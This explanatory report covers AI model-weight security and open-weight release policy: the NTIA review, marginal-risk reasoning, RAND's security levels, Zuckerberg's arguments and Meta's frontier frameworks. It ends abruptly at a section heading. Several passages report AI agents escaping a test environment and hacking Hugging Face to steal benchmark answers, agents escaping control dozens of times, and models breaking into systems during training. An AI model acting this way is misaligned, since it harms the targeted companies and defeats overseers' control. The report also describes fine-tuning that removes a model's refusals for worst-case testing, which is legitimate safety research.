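# Meta and open-weight advocates on whether securing model weights matters

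## What releasing weights means, and how the US government judged it in 2024

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A language model turns a question into an answer by passing the text through billions of small calculations, and the weights determine what each calculation does. Finding good values for them takes a lot of data and computing power. Meta, the owner of Facebook, used 3.3 million hours of processor time to train its Llama 2 models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of that time at around $6 million. The trained weights are stored in a file that costs little to copy.

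Anyone who has a model's weights and suitable hardware can run or alter the model without its developer's permission. Fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, can teach a model a minority language or the contents of a company's archive. It can also make the model stop refusing dangerous requests.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for download, though often without the training data or the full code, and sometimes under a licence that forbids certain uses. An open-source model, in the strict sense programmers use, comes with enough of the data and code, under a free enough licence, for outsiders to study and rebuild it. Companies and journalists often say "open source" when they mean only that the weights are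 downloadable.

Some people who work on AI risk think a laboratory that can't protect its weights from theft should stop training stronger models until it can. Meta and other open-weight developers put their models' weights online for anyone to download.

### Theft and publication compared

Once weights leave a developer's systems, by either route, nobody can recall them. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who already have one can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. The developer also can't see what people do with the model, because they run it on their own or rented machines. Safeguards become optional too. People also trick closed models into breaking their rules ("jailbreaking"), but the provider can respond by filtering requests, fixing the weakness or closing the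 account, none of which works on a copy on somebody else's computer.

The two routes can be hard to tell apart. Meta meant to share the weights of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but they leaked online in March 2023, within days of the model's release. Kapoor and colleagues take the leak as evidence that a developer can hardly enforce limits on who receives weights.

Someone who steals a model's weights gains something others lack and has good reason to keep the theft secret. Publishing the weights gives the same file to attackers, to the hospitals they might target, and to academics who study how such models fail. Officials also know about a published model and can test it and prepare, whereas a developer may learn of a theft months later or never. A less discussed difference is that a developer who publishes chooses which version to release, and can first filter the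 training data or train the model to refuse harmful requests. A thief takes whatever is on the server, which may be an unreleased model or a version from before safety training.

For a model of modest ability, publishing the weights looks better in nearly every way than having them stolen, because defenders benefit too. But publication looks worse than theft if the model could help a small group kill many people, because it gives every such group access at once.

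### The NTIA review

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department, in an executive order on AI, for a report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, did the work. It requested public comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events, and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) at the end of July. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that has at least tens of billions of weights, handles a wide range of tasks, and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

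NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. It added that knowing how to design such a weapon may not be the hardest part, since someone still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. It expected models to help hackers most with phishing and similar deception in the near term. It also worried that rival states could build on American weights for military and intelligence purposes, which would let them get around American export limits on advanced chips.

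The strongest evidence of harm was that people were already fine-tuning image generators to make sexual abuse images of children and fake nudes of people they knew. Those image generators had fewer than 10 billion weights, so they fell outside the executive order's definition. Size was also becoming a poor guide to capability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

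NTIA weighed these risks against many benefits. Hospitals and banks can use a model without sending their data to another company. Small firms can build products on models they could not afford to train, and academics can do safety research that requires access to a model's internals. Outside auditors can check a developer's safety claims. Wide use of American models abroad could give the United States more influence over technical norms. The agency qualified some of these benefits, noting for example that research also requires computing power and training data, which open weights do not supply.

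NTIA then compared three policies. The government could restrict the release of weights, which might keep dangerous abilities from some attackers but would slow research, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. It could accept or promote openness, which would burden developers least but leave officials with little understanding of new dangers and few ways to respond. Or it could monitor the field and build the ability to intervene, at some cost to taxpayers and companies. NTIA chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be.

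NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks clearly exceed the benefits. An appendix uses a grid to illustrate how this might work for one danger, a person using a model to build a weapon. Officials would track how much education the person needs and how hard the materials are to get. If the task takes a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, officials would take no action. If someone with a master's degree could do it using a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, officials should consider restricting either that class of model or the materials. If an average person could do it despite heavy regulation of the materials, the only option in the grid is to restrict the models. NTIA left the real thresholds to specialists.

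NTIA acknowledged that under its plan, proof of danger may arrive only after someone has released the dangerous model, when it is too late to restrict it. It proposed testing the best closed models as an early warning, reasoning that open-weight models tend to reach the same abilities months or years later. It called that interval the "policymaking runway". This approach depends on the interval staying long enough for the government to act, and on the government having the staff to do the testing. NTIA said that in 2024 the United States could not yet monitor and respond to many of these risks.

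### Marginal risk

The whole review rests on one concept. Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model's weights adds to what closed models and other existing tools already make possible. It can be put as a subtraction. Let T stand for all the tools people already have, and R(T) for the harm to expect with those tools. The marginal risk of releasing a model m is then

R(T + m) − R(T),

while R(T + m) alone is the absolute risk.

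NTIA turned this into three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must also be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models. And future releases must add to the risk from weights that are already out, because no policy can recall those. The aim was that officials should not restrict open-weight models more tightly than other systems with a similar balance of risk and benefit.

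Kapoor and colleagues break the estimate into six steps, which they illustrate with cases. In one case, the first step is to identify the threat, which is that a hacker, a small group or a state uses an open-weight model to find exploitable flaws in software. The second is to assess the risk without such models. That risk is already fairly high, since attackers have long had free tools for finding flaws, including "fuzzers", which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks. The third is to consider existing defences. Companies layer their protections, pay outsiders to report bugs, and run the same tools on their own code.

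The fourth step is to look for evidence that open weights make matters worse. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded this way. It was also not obvious that a closed model would be safer, because a request to look for bugs reads the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. Fifth, new defences looked feasible, since researchers had already used language models to extend a popular fuzzer. The last step is to state one's assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues made three large ones: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would pay to use them, and that better models would not shift the balance sharply towards attackers. Under those assumptions, the marginal risk was low.

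Kapoor and colleagues applied the same six steps to fake intimate images and reached the opposite result, judging the marginal risk considerable. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but open-weight image generators let someone with no skill make them of a specific person on a phone or laptop, and no provider could intervene.

Estimates of this kind go out of date. The conclusion about software flaws assumed a stable balance between attack and defence, and two years later that assumption looked much weaker. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during training, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Good estimates are also rare. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. *Frontier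 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tried to estimate the worst-case risks of its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Developers had usually tested how often the version they were about to release refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this was inadequate because a determined attacker would change the model first. They therefore took the role of an attacker, imagined as a skilled team with millions of dollars' worth of computing time that could train the model further but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

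They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without hurting its general ability. Then they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in hacking, using 264 practice puzzles. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

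In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and trailed it on the other three. On a separate set run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. The altered gpt-oss was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3 on all the hacking tests. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level hacking puzzles.

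OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) frames the decision to release the weights as two questions. The first, about absolute risk, is whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice real help towards making a known biological threat. The company's internal safety group concluded that even OpenAI's own best training methods did not bring the model to that level. The second, about marginal risk, is whether the release would advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It would do so only slightly, since on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level.

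The comparison was biased in both directions. For biology, gpt-oss was compared with a version of o3 that had no refusals and was not available to the public. That version represented the most an attacker might get from the closed model by tricking it, so it probably made the existing danger look larger and gpt-oss's addition smaller. But the researchers did no malicious training on the Chinese models, which made those models look weaker than they could be and gpt-oss's addition larger. The training data was also small, some of the scores were noisy, and a company was judging a product it wanted to release. The finding that gpt-oss added little in August 2025 is still credible, because the absolute scores and the comparisons agree, but it does not cover the stronger models that came afterwards.

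### When each release raises the baseline

Wallace and colleagues warn that their own measure could miss a series of releases that together make open-weight models dangerous, even though no single release is a clear jump. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" scenario.

This happens because the subtraction uses T as its baseline, and once a developer releases m, it becomes part of T for the next developer. Suppose every developer accepts a release that raises the yearly chance of some disaster by less than one percentage point, and ten releases in a row each raise it by 0.8 points. Every release passes, yet together they raise the chance by 8 points, even though each developer measured honestly and correctly.

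Open weights make the problem worse because a provider can't withdraw them to lower the baseline again, as it can with a closed model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects judging an open-weight release only against earlier ones, calling this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy."

Companies can reply that if a comparable model without protections is already available, strict protections on their own model may do little for the world's safety, and they cost money and take time. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that six developers, including Meta, refer at least implicitly to rivals' models in their safety policies, and that Anthropic and OpenAI defend the practice in roughly this way. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival and to say publicly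 when it has relaxed its measures. Comparison is also more practical, because the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is very hard to estimate, while a laboratory can compare two models.

The reply works when the rival model is as capable and less protected, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it is. It also assumes that a second dangerous model adds no risk beyond the first. Williams and colleagues doubt this because some harms grow with the number of users and an attacker can combine two models with different strengths. They say an airline could not persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

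Marginal risk is still useful in a narrower role. A developer can measure added risk from a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, so that small increases still count as they accumulate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this choice and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Alternatively, a developer can combine the comparison with a limit on absolute risk, as Wallace and colleagues recommend. NTIA's 2024 position allowed for such a limit, since it warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more. Marginal risk is a good reason not to single out open weights for harms that exist anyway, but it is inadequate as the only test for release.

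### US policy since the review

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but his administration went further than NTIA in supporting open weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the government to create a supportive environment for open-source and open-weight models, on the grounds that they help start-ups and researchers and could become global standards. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models.

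Worry about hacking then changed the policy for closed models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). In August officials showed companies the framework for carrying out the order. The framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to a Wall Street Journal story based on people familiar with the matter (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). American open-weight models are exempt, and Meta might not have to submit anything. Xinhua adds that the government could review open-weight models later if their abilities jump.

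This nearly reverses one piece of NTIA's advice, which was to define a set of models that should be tested before anyone publishes their weights. The government now tests closed models, which a company can withdraw, and exempts open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. This makes sense if open-weight models reliably trail closed ones, because tests of closed models then give early warning of what open-weight models will be able to do. If an American open-weight model ever became the best at hacking, the government's first test of it could come after its release.

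Other documents from 2026 leave the matter unsettled. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a national security technology strategy in August named 15 critical technology areas but did not mention open weights in its 24 pages, and that the White House science office still owed a separate AI plan. At the end of September, the White House released another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord. The vice president used the occasion to praise cooperation with AI companies over regulation, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). By mid-October the government had still not published the testing framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers as one of the questions without a public answer.

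## The argument that releasing weights is safer than guarding them

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an open letter titled *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. He spent much of it telling software developers why they should build on Meta's Llama models. He also answered people who wanted American laboratories to keep their weights closed so that China couldn't get them.

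He wrote that America's rivals are very good at espionage, that stealing a model is fairly easy because its weights fit on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies don't operate in a way that would make theft much harder. If so, keeping weights secret doesn't stop the states it is meant to stop. A few large companies would have the best models and hostile states would have stolen copies, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would go without. He added that keeping American development closed made it more likely that America would not lead at all.

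The argument depends only on the premise that hostile states will get the weights whether or not they are published, so that publishing them changes who else has them. It can hold even if open models are not harmless.

### How hard weights are to steal

Shortly before the letter, the American research organisation RAND published a detailed study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from government and the leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting an unpatched flaw, tricking an employee out of a password, or paying a bribe. Others, such as reading the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, are mostly limited to states. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 somewhere. One tool, a USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device,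 costs $180.

The researchers then sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and described a security level (SL) that would probably stop each group. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
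| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
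| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use; eight independent layers |

RAND's findings support much of what Zuckerberg wrote about companies' vulnerability to spies. No company could reach SL5 in 2024, and RAND thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever do much to stop the most capable states.

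The argument about the thumb drive is weaker. The largest Llama model of the time had 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a large enough drive would hold them. But a thief also has to reach a machine that stores the weights and get the file out unnoticed. RAND counts the file's size as an advantage for the defender, because large transfers are easier to monitor or prevent. If the hardware limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, copying a one-terabyte model takes at least 10 million seconds, or nearly four months. However, a busy service sends out a lot of text, and RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits would work without interfering with legitimate use.

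Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how well they protect their weights. In the talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts them at about SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to attacks by states. It also lists recent lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026 a misconfigured system revealed information about an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, and later that month the company accidentally exposed some product source code. In April an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview itself through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. These lapses suggest careless security, but none is known to have involved the theft of weights, and using a model through someone else's access is different from copying its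 weights.

Spies can also steal the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways of stealing the methods that make AI systems better. A person can pass on some of these methods in a brief conversation. RAND considers them harder to protect than weights, but not impossible. A state that steals the methods but not the weights still has to find the data and computing power to train a model.

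### What likely theft would justify

Suppose Zuckerberg is right that a determined state will get the weights. Whether Meta should then publish them depends on everybody else. Let q be the chance that a particular attacker manages to steal the weights, and H the harm to expect if that attacker has them. Guarding the weights leaves an expected harm of qH from that attacker. Publishing them raises it to H, so publication adds

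(1 − q) × H

for each attacker, and the total over all attackers has to be set against the benefits to everyone else.

Zuckerberg's point is that q may be close to 1 for a capable state, in which case publication adds almost nothing. But q is small for a terrorist cell facing a laboratory at SL3, so publication adds nearly all of H. His premises are about states, so they don't apply to this part of the total. If a model could help a small group kill many people, H is large for the attackers that good commercial security can stop. Security is also useful when it only delays a theft, because defenders have an extra year if the weights are stolen next year rather than published today.

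Bad security is also an odd reason to publish a model, because companies can improve it. Even for SL5, RAND listed only measures that need no novel research, although engineers would still have to develop many of them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* starts from much the same facts as Zuckerberg but concludes that laboratories should protect their riskiest internal models well enough to stop most state hackers, with technical and financial help from the government. In RAND's view, developers should decide whether to publish a model by asking whether its risks justify controlling access to it. Likely theft is a good reason to publish only when better protection costs too much and the model would do little harm in the hands of people who couldn't have stolen it.

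### Safety through a balance of power

Zuckerberg later changed his argument. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay published on Meta's website in August 2026, he argued mainly that safety comes from a balance of power. The theft of weights plays no part in the essay.

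He argues that no single superintelligence (an AI well beyond human ability) could be benevolent to everyone, because people disagree about what is good. Democracies handle disagreement by letting people and institutions with competing interests check one another. He would therefore give everyone a superintelligent agent that serves that person's goals. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today.

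Both halves of the lawyer example are plausible, but they are extremes. In intermediate cases, several companies might sell competing models, or hospitals and power companies might get a new tool some months before the public does. The example is also about access, which doesn't require having the weights. Everyone could use the lawyer through an app, which is how Meta itself plans to reach billions of people. To justify open weights, Zuckerberg also needs the premise that nobody should trust a provider with the power to watch, refuse or cut off its users.

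### Whether attackers and defenders gain equally

He applies the same reasoning to hacking. One person with the only superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost any system. He expects that if everyone had one, every system would become more secure than it is now, because the same tools would find the flaws and update the software.

There is something to this. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw, the fix works for everyone who installs it, while attackers have to keep finding new flaws. But someone has to install it. Take a single flaw. Let a be the chance that an attacker finds it, d the chance that a defender finds it first, and f the chance that the system's owner installs the fix in time. If these chances are independent, the attacker gets in with probability

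a × (1 − f × d).

Suppose a and d both start at 0.5, and better tools for both sides raise them to 0.9. If owners install every fix, the attacker's chance falls from 25% to 9%. If they install only half, it rises from 37.5% to 49.5%. With these numbers, better tools for everyone improve security only if owners install more than about 71% of fixes in time.

In practice, many owners are slow to fix known flaws. RAND notes that between 2015 and 2018 the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware were still using flaws from 2010–2012, and that automated scans find known weaknesses in about 40% of websites. Some products no longer get fixes from their makers. Owners also have less time than they used to, since according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026.

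Zuckerberg can reply that AI will do the updating too, and he may be right. But he is most confident about a future in which most of the world's code is verifiably secure, and weights published today enter a world that still runs old software. He allows for this by proposing that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that engineers can strengthen critical systems early. That is a good idea, but the head start it gives defenders ends when the weights are published.

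He also argues that the police and armed forces will have more computing power than criminals, so they will get more out of the same models, and that they will sometimes have better models. That is probably true overall, but attackers choose their targets, and a small hospital hit by ransomware can't use the army's computing power to defend itself. And if the authorities have better models than the public, someone must be withholding them from the public.

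### The Hugging Face break-in

As evidence, Zuckerberg cites an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. He writes that companies handling incidents like this one had relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities.

Hugging Face's own account is different. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents got into its systems in July 2026 through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and keys, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with leading closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. So the staff analysed the logs with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face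 also fixed the flaw that had let the agents in, but it doesn't credit GLM-5.2 with that.

The incident therefore supports a narrower claim than Zuckerberg's. Defenders sometimes need a capable model that no provider can block, and running it themselves also means they don't have to send stolen passwords to a provider. Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

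Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker had been its own software. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, with their refusals turned down, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype broke out of the test environment to steal the answers from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models. This also gets defenders past the filters, but OpenAI decides who counts as a defender. In November California sued the company over its testing and alleged that its agents had escaped control more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

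### Laboratories that keep their best models

Zuckerberg's boldest claim is that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them to themselves. He argues that even if they cited safety, they would be moving toward a single superintelligence that no other system could check.

OpenAI's prototype gives Zuckerberg's argument some support. The company never meant to release the model, and told the public about it after it had helped hack another business. But publishing the weights would have let anyone run the prototype with its refusals removed, roughly as it was when it attacked Hugging Face. Outside inspections and Zuckerberg's own plan to share unfinished models with the government can both make a hidden model less secret without that risk.

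By August 2026, AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies at least three times. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to pause advanced AI development, questioned why Meta thought that it or anyone else could control something far smarter (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

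This matters to the whole argument, because a balance of power among people requires agents that do what their owners want. Zuckerberg answers that people won't adopt agents they don't trust. He reasons that if billions of people are using and scrutinising agents, developers must have solved the problem of making them serve their users. But people's trust is weak evidence of that, because they have trusted plenty of products that turned out to harm them, and an agent might behave well in everyday use but badly when more is at stake.

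### Whether biology is different

Zuckerberg is more tentative about biological and chemical weapons. He writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because hacking is more profitable. He wants laboratories to keep reducing these risks in their models, and governments to control the physical materials and approve new treatments faster. He would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear.

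Past attacks may have been rare because they were difficult as well as unprofitable, and better models could make them easier. A group that wants to kill large numbers of people doesn't need a profit. The plan to change course after the first harmful cases also works much better for a closed model than an open one, since nobody can recall published weights.

Defence is slower in biology too. A software company can send out a fix in a day, whereas a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and delivered. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that detecting a biological threat and deploying countermeasures take longer to scale up. If infections double every week and a vaccine takes 20 weeks, one case becomes 2²⁰, or about a million, before the first injection. A better model might speed up vaccine design, but factories and clinics would still need time.

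Controlling materials is sensible whether or not one supports open weights. Strong controls would make a published model less dangerous, but only if governments had them in place before the weights were released.

### Other advocates, and Meta's own interest

Many people outside Meta defend open weights without relying on the claim about theft. In July 2026, 32 companies and organisations, including Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla and Meta itself, urged American policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that they stressed competition and control. They argued that a customer with its own copy of a model doesn't depend on one supplier, and that a world with only a few closed models would have single points of failure. They admitted "real and distinct risks", including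 that altered copies are hard to trace.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said after the break-in that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that every defender needed broad access to AI. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, thinks shared open systems can help protect things like voting systems and benefits offices from AI hackers. But he told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open.

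In 2024, critics similarly charged that Meta had come late to AI and was giving away a powerful model to open up a field that others led, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024). Zuckerberg was fairly frank about the business case in his letter. Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. He also disliked having had to build Meta's apps under Apple's rules, and didn't want to depend on a rival's AI in the same way.

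A commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and companies that sell closed models have an equally obvious interest in people believing that secrecy is safer. Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg about open-source AI but distrusts his company. Motive matters more for claims that outsiders can't check, such as a developer's view of how dangerous its own model is. Meta's motive is also a reason to doubt that it will keep publishing its best models once it can earn more by withholding them. On the day Zuckerberg's essay appeared, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal computer, and said it would offer developers access to a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2.

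## When Meta says it will withhold and protect a model

While Zuckerberg was arguing for release, Meta was writing rules for when it would withhold a model. Meta (2025) set out the first version in the *Frontier AI Framework*, following voluntary safety commitments it had signed in May 2024. The rules applied to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Meta replaced them in April 2026, and by October it was using a newer framework under another name.

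### How the 2025 framework works

Meta starts by listing the disasters it wants to prevent in two areas, hacking and chemical or biological weapons. An outcome goes on the list only if Meta can trace a plausible path to it, the harm would be enormous, nobody could cause it with existing tools, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to undo. One example is a fully automated break-in at a large company whose network follows the best security practices.

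Meta then writes threat scenarios, which describe how somebody could use a model to cause the outcome. In the break-in scenario, an attacker automates the whole operation, perhaps to steal the company's most valuable secrets, quickly or for much less than criminals charge. The model would need abilities such as solving complex hacking puzzles as reliably as a professional.

Meta first checks whether the model has all the abilities the scenario requires. If it does, Meta tests whether the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning roughly that attackers couldn't carry it out without the model. Each scenario is supposed to cover a step that attackers can't skip, so Meta reasons that a model that doesn't make that step possible can't lead to the disaster. This reasoning holds only if there is no way around the step, and Meta admitted in the 2026 version that it can't claim to have anticipated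 every scenario.

The results put the model at one of three risk thresholds, based partly on uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to carry out a harmful task.

| Threshold | What the model could do | Meta's response | Who may use the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enable a scenario, with no safeguard that fixes this in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |
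| High | Give significant uplift towards a scenario, but not enable it | Do not release | A core research team |
| Moderate | Give no significant uplift | Release | Depends on the release plan |

Meta also promised to protect high and critical models against hacking and exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights out of its systems. For critical models, it promised this only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". It set no such condition for high models, so its promise is weaker for the more dangerous models. The technical condition is reasonable, since RAND found that no company could keep out the most capable states in 2024. The commercial condition is harder to defend, because Meta decides how much expense is too much.

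"Stop development" could also be reversed. Meta would pause and look for other barriers between the scenario and the disaster, such as a material that attackers would still find hard to get. If it found one, it would write a new scenario that accounted for that barrier and rate the model again. If it found none, it would not develop the model further until it had adequate safeguards.

These rules imply that weight security sometimes matters. If Meta keeps a high-risk model in-house and somebody steals the weights, the thief will have a model that the public lacks, which is the outcome Zuckerberg warned about in 2024. Meta disagrees with more cautious laboratories about which models are dangerous enough to guard, but it accepts that some would be. Strong security takes a long time to build, so a company that expects to train such a model has to start building it before testing confirms that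 a model is that dangerous.

### What changed in April 2026

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the second version as "significantly updated and more rigorous". This is only half right, because models now reach the upper thresholds more easily, but reaching them has fewer consequences.

In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model is high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario (be a material factor in it). A model is now critical if merely continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario. It is also critical if deploying it could uniquely enable a scenario (be the essential controlling factor in it) and no safeguard fixes that in the planned deployment.

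Meta's response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This matters less than it seems, because in 2025 Meta could already release such a model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. The change at the critical threshold, from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations", is more serious. In the table of thresholds, Meta allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but doesn't define acceptable. In the text below the table, it commits to continuing only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta follows this stricter sentence, the old promise mostly survives. But Meta removed the plain promise in the 2025 introduction to stop developing a critical model it couldn't fix.

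Meta also no longer limits access to the weights of high-risk models to a core research team, or to those of critical models to a few experts. It promises "heightened access controls" instead, and the commercial qualifier still applies at the critical threshold. Meta says it can't restrict a critical model's weights tightly enough while actively developing the model, because too many people need to work with it. So besides costing money, the best protection slows or stops the research.

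The 2026 version also improves how Meta chooses which disasters to guard against. The 2025 version counted a disaster only if nobody could cause it with existing tools, so every dangerous model that a rival published could have shortened Meta's list. The 2026 version compares against existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", which keeps a series of releases from raising the baseline. This partly answers the worry of Williams and colleagues about developers who judge their own risks by their competitors'.

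Meta also added loss of control as a risk, meaning that people permanently lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. For now, it treats it as a warning sign if developers can't reliably judge a model before deploying it or can't monitor it afterwards, and it tests for both. It wants more research before it sets thresholds for a model that uses a security flaw to copy its own weights out. Meta thinks loss of control may be about as likely with a model it uses only internally as with one it publishes, so withholding the weights doesn't solve the problem.

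### The tests and their numbers

The 2026 version contains some sample numbers. For hacking, Meta starts with simple puzzles, each with one target and few defences. If the model has less than a 75% chance of solving them within ten attempts in every category, it is moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and won't deploy it until it has finished harder tests. That is a low bar. If each attempt at a puzzle succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten is

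1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which reaches 75% when p is only about 13%.

A low bar makes sense for a test used to decide which models need a closer look. On the much harder tests, a model could be rated high for taking over a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, or for writing working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

Meta's example of a biology test is BioTIER, SecureBio's set of dangerous requests. A model above the moderate threshold has to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. When testers use typical tricks to get around its safeguards, the minimum drops to 40%, so a model can give unsafe answers to up to 60% of those requests and still pass. Meta says it may demand more of stronger models, and with a closed model it can also ban people who keep trying.

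Meta requires extra tests before an open release. It trains the model further in the dangerous field to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. It also tests the safeguards against people who can retrain the model themselves. For a closed model, it considers attackers who can only send requests, and it takes into account the security measures that protect the weights. A closed model's safety rating therefore depends on outsiders not obtaining its weights.

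### One model under both versions

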